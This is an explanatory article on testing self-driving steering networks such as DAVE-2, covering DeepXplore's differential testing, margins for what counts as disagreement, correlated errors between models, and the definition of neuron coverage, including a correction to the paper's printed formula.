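# White-box testing of self-driving steering networks: disagreement between networks and neuron coverage

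## Steering networks and the problem of testing them

A steering network is a neural network that takes the image from a car's front camera and outputs a steering angle, without separate programs to find the lane markings, plan a path or calculate how far to turn the wheel. White-box testing examines the values inside the network as well as the angles it outputs. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) introduced this kind of testing in *DeepXplore*. They gave the same images to several steering networks, changed the images step by step until the networks disagreed, and used the networks' internal activity to guide the search towards behaviour that earlier images had not triggered.

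Testers use this indirect method because nobody can say in advance the right steering angle for every picture a camera might take. A tester who makes up a new picture therefore has no correct angle to check the network's output against.

### DAVE-2, a network that imitates a driver

The three driving networks in that work are variants of DAVE-2, which the chip maker Nvidia built in 2015 and 2016. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) describe how they collected its training data. They drove on ordinary roads, mostly in central New Jersey, while three cameras behind the windscreen filmed the road and a recorder logged the driver's steering. By late March 2016 they had about 72 hours of driving. They kept only the stretches where the driver stayed in lane, took ten frames from each second of video, and included a larger share of curves so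 that the network would not be biased towards driving straight.

Good driving alone is poor training data because a good driver seldom shows how to get back from the edge of the lane. The team therefore added images in which the car appeared to have drifted or turned away from its lane, and paired each with a steering command that would bring the car back in two seconds.

An image passes through nine layers. The first rescales the pixel values in a fixed way. The next five are convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image (5 by 5 in the first three layers, 3 by 3 in the last two) and compute how strongly each patch matches each filter. Three fully connected layers, where every unit takes input from every unit of the layer before, then reduce the result to one number. Bojarski and colleagues did not explicitly train the network to detect road edges, but when they plotted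 the output of the first two convolutional layers for an unpaved road, the outline of the road was clearly visible.

DAVE-2 outputs $1/r$, where $r$ is the turning radius in metres, negative for left turns and positive for right. A right-hand bend with a radius of 100 metres gives 0.01, and a straight road gives 0, whereas $r$ itself would be infinite. Researchers who rebuilt the network on other data usually had it output the steering wheel angle instead.

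These are small research models from the 2010s. DAVE-2 has about 250,000 parameters and works from a single camera image. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that by 2020 DAVE-2's successor at Nvidia produced a planned path instead of a steering angle. Present-day driving models are far larger.

### Neurons, activations and gradients

Each layer is made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result for a given image is the neuron's activation. In these networks, the function is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero.

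Suppose a neuron has two inputs, with weights 2 and −3, and a bias of −0.1. For inputs 0.5 and 0.2, the sum is 1.0 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.3, and the neuron outputs 0.3. If the second input rises to 0.4, the sum falls to −0.3, so the neuron outputs 0 and contributes nothing to the layers after it.

Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network's outputs are close to the human driver's. It uses the gradient, a list of numbers that gives how fast an output changes when each quantity it depends on changes slightly. The gradient can be taken with respect to the input or the weights, and white-box testing depends on the difference. In the example, with inputs 0.5 and 0.2, the output rises by 2 for every unit added to the first input and falls by 3 for every unit added to the second, so the gradient with respect to the input is (2, −3). The gradient with respect to the weights is (0.5, 0.2),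 the same as the inputs. With the second pair of inputs, the neuron outputs zero and both gradients are zero, so a slight change to any input or weight doesn't change the output.

For a whole network, the chain rule of calculus combines these derivatives layer by layer, from the output back to the image. Pei and colleagues write the result as

$$G = \nabla_{x} f(\theta, x) = \frac{\partial y}{\partial x}$$

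where $x$ is the image, $\theta$ stands for all the weights and biases, and $y$ is the output of any neuron one cares to pick, including the last one, which gives the steering angle. $G$ has one entry for every pixel value. Training holds the images fixed and moves the weights in whatever direction lowers the error. A tester with a finished network does the reverse, holding the weights fixed and moving the image, and $G$ gives the direction that raises the chosen output fastest.

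### Twenty-eight minutes of driving

Pei and colleagues trained and tested their steering networks on a public dataset from Udacity, not on Nvidia's recordings. Udacity, an online education company, had run an open competition to predict steering angles from camera images. They report 101,396 training images and 5,614 test images, each paired with the angle of the steering wheel at that moment.

The five trips in the Udacity data last 1,694 seconds in total, a little over 28 minutes, according to *Controlling Steering Angle for Cooperative Self-driving Vehicles* (Valiente, Zaman and colleagues, 2019). Three cameras recorded at about 20 frames a second, so the roughly 100,000 images come from about 34,000 moments, and each moment looks much like the one before it. *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition* (Du, Guo and Simpson, 2019) describes each trip. The longest,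 at 791 seconds, follows a mostly two-lane road with heavy shadows and turns so tight that much of the road is outside the centre camera's view. The shortest is 99 seconds of divided highway. None of the five descriptions mentions night, rain or snow.

The usual score for a network on such data is the mean squared error. For $n$ images, with recorded angles $y_i$ and predicted angles $\hat{y}_i$, it is

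$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2$$

The root mean squared error, which is the square root of the mean squared error, is easier to read because it has the same units as the steering angle. In the Udacity data, angles are in radians (one radian is about 57 degrees).

Pei and colleagues report one minus the mean squared error as "accuracy", and their three steering networks score 99.91%, 99.94% and 99.96%. These figures deserve some suspicion, because steering angles in radians are mostly small numbers and squaring makes them smaller still. When Du and colleagues trained a copy of DAVE-2 on heavily distorted images, its root mean squared error on held-out images was 0.19, which they describe as hardly better than always predicting an angle of zero. If always predicting zero gives a root mean squared error of about 0.2, its mean squared error is 0.04, and its "accuracy"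 on those images would be about 96%.

### What a good average can hide

A network can score well on average and still get a few images badly wrong. Suppose a network is off by 0.02 radians, about one degree of steering wheel, on all but five of the 5,614 test images, and by a full radian, about 57 degrees, on those five. Its score on the scale above is 99.87%. If it had been off by only 0.02 radians on those five as well, the score would have been 99.96%. Nobody comparing two networks would worry about a difference of 0.09 percentage points, although here it comes from five large steering errors.

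Real errors are uneven too, as in the made-up example. Valiente and colleagues rebuilt DAVE-2 and tested it on Udacity images kept out of training. The root mean squared error was 0.098 and the mean absolute error, which averages the sizes of the errors without squaring them, was 0.062. The two figures would be equal if every error were the same size, and the first would be about 1.25 times the second if the errors followed a bell curve around zero. Here the ratio is nearly 1.6, so a minority of images must have errors well above the typical one. The two averages don't show which images those are or whether a car could tolerate the errors.

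A more serious problem is that some driving situations never appear in the held-out images. An average over test data estimates performance on the road only as far as the data resemble the road, and Ben Braiek and Khomh (2018), in *On Testing Machine Learning Programs*, note that a close match often can't be achieved in practice. The problem is greater with video. If a developer shuffles the frames of a drive and keeps a fifth of them for testing, nearly every test frame has an almost identical training frame recorded a twentieth of a second earlier or later. A low error on such a test shows only that the network can steer on the same stretch of road in the same light. Recording more driving helps, but dangerous combinations of conditions are rare and slow to collect, which makes it appealing to create test images deliberately.

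### Who says what the right angle is?

In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether a program's output is correct. For a payroll program, it can be a clerk with a calculator. The oracle problem arises when no oracle exists or when using one often takes too much effort. Ben Braiek and Khomh trace this problem in machine learning to how networks get their rules. Training infers the rules from examples instead of a programmer writing them down, so there may be no complete specification to check the output against.

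A steering network comes with one oracle, the human driver's recorded steering angle. It covers only the recorded images, and even there it is a loose standard, since several angles may be safe on the same stretch of road. Bojarski and colleagues reported in 2020 that Nvidia's drivers typically strayed from the middle of the lane with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, and they eventually replaced the driver's path with lane centres marked by hand. People can label new images, but they make mistakes, and hand labelling is too expensive for a method that produces thousands of test images.

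### Why code coverage says little about a network

Testers of ordinary software also want to know how much of a program their tests have tried. The standard measure is code coverage, the share of its lines that at least one test has run. Pei and colleagues give the example of a bug in a branch that runs only when the input equals one particular number. Random tests will almost never reach that branch, but a coverage report lists it as never run, so a tester can write the missing test.

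Code coverage fails as a measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. The code that runs a network performs the same short sequence of multiplications and additions on a picture of a sunny motorway as on a picture of a cat. The network treats the two differently because of its weights, which the program handles as data. Each ReLU neuron acts a little like a branch, on for some images and off for others, but one line of code computes a whole layer of them and counts as covered whichever neurons are on.

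Pei and colleagues measured code coverage and neuron activation in fifteen networks, three of them for steering. Ten randomly chosen test inputs ran 100% of the code lines in every network, so code coverage cannot be used to distinguish a careful test set from a careless one. In the steering networks, the same ten inputs drove only 2.5% to 3.9% of the neurons above a fairly high activation level. These percentages depend on the level chosen, so they do not by themselves show that counting neurons is a good measure of testing.

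### Black-box and white-box access

In black-box testing, the tester only supplies inputs and looks at outputs, while in white-box testing the tester can also read the source code of ordinary software or the weights, activations and gradients of a network.

Access to a network's weights makes testing much faster. Suppose a tester wants to know which changes to a Udacity image would turn the wheel further left. The image has 640 by 480 pixels with three colour values each, or 921,600 values in total. A black-box tester who changed them one at a time would have to run the network 921,600 times, plus once for the original image. A tester with the weights can get all the answers from one forward and one backward pass through the layers. This requires access that a car's maker has but an outside tester usually lacks.

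The best-known use of input gradients is the adversarial example, an image altered so slightly that a person notices nothing while the network's output changes a great deal. The trick is that many tiny changes add up. If every pixel value moves by a small amount $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its entry in the gradient, the output shifts by roughly $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the sizes of all the entries. Say the pixel values run from 0 to 1, each moves by 0.01, and the average entry is a mere 0.0001. Over 921,600 values that comes to about 0.9 radians of steering. (The estimate is rough, because the gradient itself changes as the image moves.)

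Adversarial examples avoid the oracle problem because the altered image looks the same as the original, so the correct steering angle stays the same. Pei and colleagues object that this works only while the change is invisible, since a person has to check whether a larger change alters the correct answer. Larger changes are common on the road, where the sun comes out or dirt lands on the lens. In the example that opens their paper, just darkening the picture is enough to send a copy of DAVE-2 towards a guardrail. To test a network on many such pictures without labelling them by hand, a tester needs another source for the correct answer, or at least for a warning that the network's answer is wrong.

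## Disagreement between networks as a sign of error

Comparing steering networks can reveal a likely error even when nobody knows the correct angle. If three networks built for the same task receive the same picture, and one steers left while the other two steer right, at least one of them is probably wrong. Software testers call this differential testing, and they used it on ordinary programs long before anyone tried it on neural networks.

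### Compilers and certificate checkers

A C compiler translates programs written in the language C into instructions that a machine can run. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how McKeeman and his colleagues at the computer maker DIGITAL tested several C compilers against each other. One program wrote random C programs, the compilers translated them, and another program compared what the translated programs printed. Differences in what they printed, crashes and endless loops were all candidate bugs.

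The method uses computer time to save human effort. Compilers that people already rely on give the same output on nearly all tests, so a person only has to look at the few tests on which they differ. An automatic procedure first shortened each of these tests, typically from 500 or 600 lines of C to a few lines, and a person then worked out which compiler was wrong. Most of the bugs were in the compilers that DIGITAL used for comparison, not in its own.

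Two compilers can also differ without either being wrong, because the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler writer. McKeeman and his colleagues ran each suspicious program again with checks around its arithmetic, and discarded the test if the program had broken the standard's rules. They also printed decimal numbers to only a few digits to hide harmless rounding differences.

Later testers compared programs that check website certificates, the digital documents a browser uses to confirm that it has reached the right site. They randomly combined parts of real certificates into new ones and looked for any that one program accepted and another rejected. Kexin Pei and Suman Jana, who co-wrote DeepXplore, had worked on testing such programs before they applied the idea to neural networks.

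When two compilers or two certificate checkers disagree, an expert can usually consult a written standard to see which one is right. There is no such standard for the correct steering angle in a given picture.

### Three networks on one bend

In a hypothetical example, three networks receive a picture of a gentle left-hand bend where any steering wheel angle between 0.05 and 0.15 radians to the left keeps the car in its lane.

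| Angles from the three networks (radians) | Wrong angles | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 left, 0.11 left, 0.30 right | 0.30 right | Correct alarm; the odd one out is the faulty network |
| 0.30 right, 0.29 right, 0.10 left | 0.30 right, 0.29 right | Correct alarm, but the odd one out is the only network that is right |
| 0.05 left, 0.10 left, 0.15 left | none | False alarm, if the tester counts differences this small |
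| 0.30 right, 0.29 right, 0.31 right | all three | No alarm; the test misses the error |

When one network disagrees with the others, it may be the only one that is right. This doesn't matter to a tester who only wants pictures on which some network fails, but it matters a great deal to one who then tries to repair the differing network, because the repair could spoil the only good one. Deciding whether that network is right or wrong takes a person or evidence beyond the three steering angles.

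False alarms of the kind in the table cannot happen when each picture has exactly one correct class. If one network classifies a handwritten digit as a 3 and another classifies it as an 8, at least one of them is wrong. Pei and colleagues define disagreement for this situation. Their search starts from a picture that all the networks put in the same class and succeeds when at least one network puts the changed picture in a different class. Steering networks output angles instead of classes, and the paper doesn't specify how far apart two angles must be to count as different. Readers have to look in the released driving program for the rule behind its steering results.

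### How far apart is a disagreement?

Some rule is necessary, since two networks almost never output exactly the same number. The simplest is a fixed margin $\delta$. The networks disagree on a picture if

$$\max_k y_k - \min_k y_k > \delta$$

where $y_k$ is the angle from network $k$.

Engineers have used such margins for decades. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions the slat and flap control of the Airbus A310, where two separately developed programs run side by side and the system disconnects itself if their outputs differ by more than a set amount. *Arguing Machines* (2017) describes a similar steering arrangement that calls on a human supervisor when two systems differ by more than a constant threshold. Lowering the threshold lets fewer errors through but gives the human more work. A tester faces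 the same trade-off between missed errors and false alarms.

Knight (1987), in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, points out that specifications often set a tolerance for a real-valued quantity and that all values within it are equivalent. For a steering network, the tester has to choose the tolerance, and so the margin beyond which two outputs count as disagreeing.

One guide is the size of the networks' everyday errors. Take two networks as accurate as the copy of DAVE-2 that Valiente and colleagues built, with a root mean squared error of 0.098 radians. If their errors are independent and follow a bell curve around zero, the difference between their angles has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \times 0.098$, or about 0.139 radians. A margin of 0.1 radians would then flag 47% of ordinary pictures, and a margin of 0.3 would still flag 3%. The scores of Pei and colleagues'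 three networks correspond to errors of only 0.02 to 0.03 radians, and for any two of those a margin of 0.1 would flag 1% or less. (Real errors include more large ones than a bell curve does, so these percentages are rough.)

Even a well-chosen margin represents different amounts of danger at different speeds. On a car with a wheelbase of 2.8 metres and a steering ratio of 15 to 1, an extra 0.1 radians at the steering wheel moves the car sideways in the first second by about 12 centimetres at 36 km/h and by more than a metre at 108 km/h.

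Another option is to count a disagreement only when the angles point in opposite directions, which fits Pei and colleagues' illustration of one car turning left while others turn right. Researchers studying attacks on networks from the Udacity competition took a related approach and replaced each angle with a class (left, straight or right), using a limit they chose on the advice of experts. The definition of disagreement for classes then becomes usable again, but two angles that differ only slightly count as a disagreement if they fall on opposite sides of the limit. The table below applies four possible rules to the same pairs of angles, with a margin of 0.2 radians and a limit of 0.1 for the classes.

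| Two angles (radians) | Margin only | Opposite directions | Left, straight, right | Opposite directions and margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 left, 0.01 right | agree | disagree | agree | agree |
| 0.09 left, 0.11 left | agree | agree | disagree | agree |
| 0.15 left, 0.60 left | disagree | agree | agree | agree |
| 0.15 left, 0.15 right | disagree | disagree | disagree | disagree |

The pair 0.15 left and 0.60 left is the most worrying, because only the plain margin catches it. The angles are about 26 degrees of steering wheel apart, and the larger one could take the car off the road on a gentle bend. But a plain margin gives more false alarms on sharp bends, where several quite different angles may be safe. No rule is best for every road, and a count of steering disagreements means little without the rule used to produce it.

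### Do separately built systems make the same mistakes?

If all the networks are wrong in the same way, no choice of margin will reveal the mistake. Pei and colleagues acknowledge this limit but don't consider it significant in practice, because most networks are "independently constructed and trained" and so are unlikely to share a mistake.

Engineers had used the same argument for ordinary software. If two teams write a program separately from one specification, a tester can run both on a huge number of cases and accept the output wherever they agree. Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had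 to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not weed out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random cases and compared the outputs with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

Independent programs will sometimes fail on the same case by coincidence, so the question is how often. If program $i$ fails on a random case with probability $p_i$, the probability that two or more fail together is

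$$P_{\text{more}} = 1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \neq i} (1 - p_j)$$

The chance that at least two programs fail on the same case is one minus the chance that none fails, minus the chance that exactly one does. Using the failure rates from Knight and Leveson's experiment, The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) predicts about 127 joint failures in a million cases if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, and on two cases eight of the 27 programs failed together.

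Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases, but about half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people to the same mistake.

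Supporters of multi-version software criticized the experiment, and the two researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper had cautioned that the result came from a single problem and might not extend to others, but the result has held up when others repeated the exercise. Most recently, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding systems instead of students. On a million cases, the 48 programs that passed the entry test produced 429 joint failures, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of these joint failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

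### Shared errors between networks

Pei and colleagues' three steering networks are hard to call independent. All three are variants of DAVE-2 trained on the same 28 minutes of driving, so they have more in common than the students' programs did. If those recordings contain no night driving, none of the networks has had a chance to learn to drive at night.

Studies of other kinds of model also give reason to expect shared errors. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained several types of model on the same data and calculated the correlation between their errors, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means that the errors rise and fall together exactly. Every pair of models that predicted house prices, which are continuous quantities like steering angles, had a positive correlation. On small photographs, the errors of two convolutional networks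 correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with those of other types of model. None of these models steered a car, and the researchers did not try to make them as accurate as possible. Still, three variants of one convolutional design are a poor choice for avoiding shared errors.

Improving the networks may not stop them from sharing errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two language models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one collection of results and 60% on another, about double the baseline or more. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, a trend that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports. This is weak evidence about steering networks, because answering questions in text is very different from steering.

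Even a modest overlap matters a great deal. Say three networks each steer wrongly on 5% of pictures. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on

$$0.05^3 = 0.000125$$

of the pictures, or 0.0125%, which is about one in 8,000. Now say that two of those five percentage points have a shared cause, such as low sun in the camera, which makes all three networks steer the same wrong way. All three are then wrong on at least 2% of pictures, or one in 50. In a set of 10,000 pictures, each network is wrong on 500, and on 200 of these the others make the same error and the test gives no alarm. The test misses 40% of each network's errors, and a longer search for disagreements can't recover them, because on those pictures the networks agree.

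The figure of two points out of five is hypothetical but not extreme. If the remaining errors are independent, it gives a correlation of about 0.39 between any two networks' errors. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) reports correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between language models on whether they solved the same 500 calculation problems.

For errors that happen a few times in a hundred, a developer can easily use labelled pictures to measure the overlap and check whether it is small enough. This is much harder for the rare failures that matter most on the road. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software requires.

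Using very different networks would reduce the overlap, but it would also change what the search finds. Pei and colleagues compared a small digit-reading network with slightly altered copies of itself. When the copy had one more filter in each convolutional layer, the search took about 70 steps on average to find an image that the two networks classified differently. With four more filters, it took about 19. When the training data differed by only one image out of 60,000, the search found no disagreement in 1,000 steps. Near-copies are therefore poorly suited to this kind of testing, because their disagreements are hard to find and their shared errors stay hidden.

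### Majority votes, medians and means

Pei and colleagues also label each picture the search produces with the class that most of the networks chose, so a developer can add it to the training data without labelling it by hand. They tried this on three digit-reading networks, adding 100 generated pictures to the original 60,000 and training for five more rounds. Average accuracy rose by 1 to 3% more than it did with the same number of adversarial or randomly chosen pictures.

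A vote can help even when errors overlap. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, single programs failed on average 387 times in a million cases, and groups of three that decided by majority failed 131 times. Each of the three imaginary steering networks above is wrong on 5% of pictures. If we count two wrong networks as a wrong majority, the majority is wrong on about 0.7% of pictures when errors are independent, and on about 2.3% with the shared cause.

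But a majority vote is less reliable on the pictures being labeled, because the networks disagree on them. If the networks' errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 5% of the disagreements, compared with 0.7% of all pictures, because the disagreements exclude the pictures that every network gets right. A deliberate search doesn't sample disagreements at random, so the real figure could be higher or lower.

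Voting is harder still with steering angles, because three networks will usually output three different numbers and no angle has a majority. The obvious substitutes are the mean and the median (the middle value when the angles are in order), but one bad network can reverse the direction of the mean. If two networks output 0.10 and 0.12 radians to the left and one outputs 0.50 to the right, the mean is 0.09 to the right, while the median is a sensible 0.10 to the left.

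The mean does better when all the errors are small. For three independent errors that follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean has an error of about $0.58\sigma$ and the median about $0.67\sigma$. For the mean, the effect of shared errors is also easy to calculate. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the standard deviation of its error is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1 + 2\rho}{3}}$$

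With $\rho = 0.5$, the standard deviation of the mean is $0.82\sigma$, so most of the benefit of averaging is lost. Neither the mean nor the median reduces a bias that all the networks share. If all three networks steer 0.2 radians too far to the right, their mean and median are also 0.2 radians too far to the right.

Averaging can also fail when two steering angles are safe but an angle between them is not. If one network steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, the mean of their angles steers straight at it. With three networks, the median is an angle that one of them predicted, but it may still be unsafe. For training, it would be more sensible to keep a median label only if at least two networks predicted angles close to it, and to send the rest to a person. If the image was made by altering a recorded frame, the human driver's angle is another possible reference, provided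 that the alteration should not change the steering.

Many disagreements may come from very few separate faults. McKeeman found that random tests of compilers hit the same bug repeatedly until someone fixed it. Testing networks has the same problem, because once they disagree on an image, tiny changes to it produce many more images on which they disagree for the same reason. Pei and colleagues also used neuron activity to guide the search, hoping to find a wider variety of faults.

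## Neuron coverage: definition and calculation

To steer a search towards behaviour that earlier images have not triggered, a tester has to keep track of which neurons those images activated. Pei and colleagues turned this record into a score, neuron coverage, which is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test image activates above a chosen threshold. In symbols,

$$\text{NCov}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \exists\, x \in T,\ \text{out}(n, x) > t\}|}{|N|}$$

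where $N$ is the set of neurons, $T$ is the set of test images, $\text{out}(n, x)$ is the output of neuron $n$ for image $x$, and $t$ is the activation threshold. The symbol $\exists$ means "there is at least one", and the vertical bars give the number of members in a set.

Adding a new image can raise neuron coverage but never lower it. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) compares neuron coverage to statement coverage, a form of code coverage.

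### An error in the printed formula

The formula in the DeepXplore paper uses $\forall$ ("for all") where the one above uses $\exists$ ("there exists"). Taken literally, the paper's formula counts only the neurons that every test image activates. The table shows the difference for an imaginary network with four neurons and a threshold of 0.

| Neuron | Output for image A | Output for image B | Active for at least one image | Active for both images |
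|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | yes | no |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0 | 0.3 | yes | no |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | no | no |

Counting the neurons active for at least one image gives a coverage of 3/4. Counting only those active for both, as the printed formula does, gives 1/4. Under that formula, adding images can lower the score but never raise it.

Pei and colleagues clearly meant "at least one". They use those words to describe one of their experiments, and their search keeps a running record of every neuron that any image has activated. Later definitions agree. Huang and colleagues' general formula for coverage uses $\exists$, and Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *RobOT*, count a neuron as soon as one test input takes it over the threshold. *Neuron Coverage for Deep Learning Networks* (2022), a tool from MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB, does the same.

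### Five neurons out of eight

Pei and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a toy network that sorts pictures into cars and faces. It has eight neurons, each labeled with the feature it responds to, such as "Nose" or "Red". For a picture of a red car, five neurons have an output above 0, so the coverage is 5/8, or 0.625.

If the tester adds a picture of a face that activates four neurons, including two that the picture of the car did not activate, coverage rises to 7/8, or 0.875. Adding a picture of a second red car that activates the same five neurons as the first does not change the coverage.

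The score depends on how the network is put together as well as on what it computes. If an engineer replaces one neuron with two exact copies and halves the weights on their outputs, the network gives the same answer as before for every possible picture. But the coverage of the red car changes from 5/8 to 6/9 if the engineer copied an active neuron, and to 5/9 if the neuron was inactive. (Code coverage has a similar weakness, since a programmer can split one line into two.)

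### The activation threshold

Raising the threshold never increases the coverage. In the four-neuron example, the two images cover 75% of the neurons at a threshold of 0, 50% at 0.5 and 25% at 0.8.

Pei and colleagues use an activation threshold of 0 for most of their experiments, 0.25 for one and 0.75 for another. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), two of whom also worked on DeepXplore, use 0.2 throughout their work on steering networks. An example in *Source code for mindarmour.fuzz_testing.model_coverage_metrics*, from the machine-learning library MindSpore, uses 0.1.

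The choice of threshold has a large effect on how many neurons count as activated in real networks. One of Pei and colleagues' digit-reading networks has 268 neurons. At a threshold of 0.75, ten random images together activated 25.7% of them, or about 69. In another experiment on the same network, where the paper's default threshold of 0 applies, a single image activated about 84 on average.

For a ReLU neuron, 0 is the only threshold with a clear meaning, because a neuron that outputs 0 passes nothing on to the next layer. Zero also matters mathematically, because the network's final sum is a linear function of the pixel values as long as an image changes without switching any ReLU on or off. When a ReLU switches, that linear function changes. Huang and colleagues accordingly define neuron coverage by whether the ReLU lets its input through. With a zero threshold, however, an output of 0.0001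 counts as much as an output of 10. A higher threshold screens out faint activity, but the network provides no basis for choosing between, for example, 0.2 and 0.75.

### Scaling each layer from 0 to 1

A threshold of 0.75 would mean little if one layer's outputs ran up to 0.5 and another's up to 50. Where the layers of a network have different ranges, Pei and colleagues therefore rescale the outputs of each layer for each image:

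$$\text{scaled}(n, x) = \frac{\text{out}(n, x) - \min}{\max - \min}$$

The scaling uses the minimum and maximum outputs of all the neurons in the same layer for the same image. Outputs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 become 0, 0.25 and 1, as do outputs ten times larger (1, 2 and 5), so the overall size of a layer's outputs no longer matters.

After scaling, the score measures whether a neuron responds strongly compared with its neighbours. If the three outputs change from 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 to 0.1, 0.3 and 2.1, the middle neuron responds more strongly than before, but its scaled value falls from 0.25 to 0.1. At Tian and colleagues' threshold of 0.2, it would no longer count as active.

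Unless all the outputs in a layer are equal, the neuron with the highest output gets a scaled value of 1 and the one with the lowest gets 0. So every image, even a completely black one, activates at least one neuron in such a layer at any threshold below 1. If all the outputs are equal, the formula divides zero by zero. This always happens in a layer with a single neuron, such as the one that outputs the steering angle.

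Scaling a whole layer also doesn't correct for differences in scale between its neurons. With ReLU, an engineer can multiply one neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten without changing the network's steering predictions. In a layer with outputs 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, doing this to the second neuron changes the outputs to 0.1, 2 and 0.5, and the scaled values from 0, 0.25 and 1 to 0, 1 and 0.21. At a threshold of 0.75, the second neuron is now active instead of the third. A zero threshold on the unscaled outputs avoids this problem.

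### Counting convolutional filters

A neuron in a fully connected layer has one output per image, but a convolutional filter has one for each position as it slides across the image. The tester can count the filter as one neuron or each position as a separate one.

Pei and colleagues report 1,560 neurons for two of their three steering networks, DAVE-orig and DAVE-norminit. *End to End Vehicle Lateral Control Using a Single Fisheye Camera* (2018) lists the layers of a close copy of DAVE-2, and its numbers fit that total exactly:

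$$\underbrace{24 + 36 + 48 + 64 + 64}_{236\ \text{filters}} + \underbrace{1164 + 100 + 50 + 10}_{1324\ \text{fully connected}} = 1560$$

Each filter therefore counts once, and the neuron that outputs the angle doesn't count at all. Of the 1,560 neurons, 236, or 15%, are convolutional. The layer of 1,164 neurons makes up 75% of the total, so coverage for these networks depends mostly on that layer.

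The 1,164-neuron layer probably did not exist in Nvidia's own network. Bojarski and colleagues describe three fully connected layers and about 250,000 parameters. In the close copy, the connections into the 1,164 neurons need 1,152 × 1,164 weights, or about 1.34 million, more than five times Nvidia's total. Without that layer, the copy would have about 252,000 parameters and only 396 neurons, 60% of them convolutional. Activating every filter and nothing else would then give 60% coverage instead of 15%.

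If every position counted as a separate neuron, the convolutional layers would make up 99% of all neurons in the copy, and the fully connected layers would hardly affect the score. For an image of 200 by 66 pixels, each filter in the first layer has 31 × 98 = 3,038 outputs, and the five convolutional layers together have 106,872.

If each filter counts as one neuron, the tester has to combine its outputs into a single number. The DeepXplore paper doesn't explain how. Tian and colleagues average them, as do MathWorks and MindSpore. An average can rank a filter that responds weakly everywhere above one that responds strongly to something small. For example, a filter that outputs 5 at 30 of its 3,038 positions, perhaps because of a distant road sign, and 0 elsewhere has an average of about 0.05, while one that outputs 0.1 everywhere has an average of 0.1. If the tester used the largest output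 instead, the first filter would score 5 and the second 0.1.

When Pei and colleagues measured how long their search takes to reach 100% coverage, they ignored the fully connected layers of the image networks, because some neurons in those layers are very hard to activate. For DAVE-orig, 100% coverage in that experiment therefore refers only to its 236 filters.

### Ten images and the code-coverage comparison

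To argue for neuron coverage, Pei and colleagues point out that the ten random inputs ran every line of code but activated at most a third of the neurons in any network. The table gives the results for the steering networks at a threshold of 0.75.

| Steering network | Neurons | Neuron coverage | Neurons activated (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-orig | 1,560 | 2.5% | 39 |
| DAVE-norminit | 1,560 | 3.1% | 48 |
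| DAVE-dropout | 844 | 3.9% | 33 |

Unlike code coverage, neuron coverage can still increase after ten images. On three digit-reading networks, ten images covered between 25.7% and 33.1% of the neurons, and the full test set of 10,000 images covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6%. For the networks that detect malicious PDF files, however, the full test set covered 100% of the neurons, so coverage could not rise any further.

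The low percentages for the steering networks are largely due to how Pei and colleagues counted activated neurons. At a threshold of 0.75, a neuron counts only if its output is close to the highest in its layer, and few of the 1,164 neurons in the largest layer are likely to meet that condition. If Pei and colleagues scaled all nine layers of DAVE-orig, a single image would have activated at least nine neurons, the strongest in each layer. Ten images would have activated at least 90 if the strongest neuron in every layer had been different for each image. They activated about 39, so some neurons must have been the strongest repeatedly, which is unsurprising for ten road images from the same small test set.

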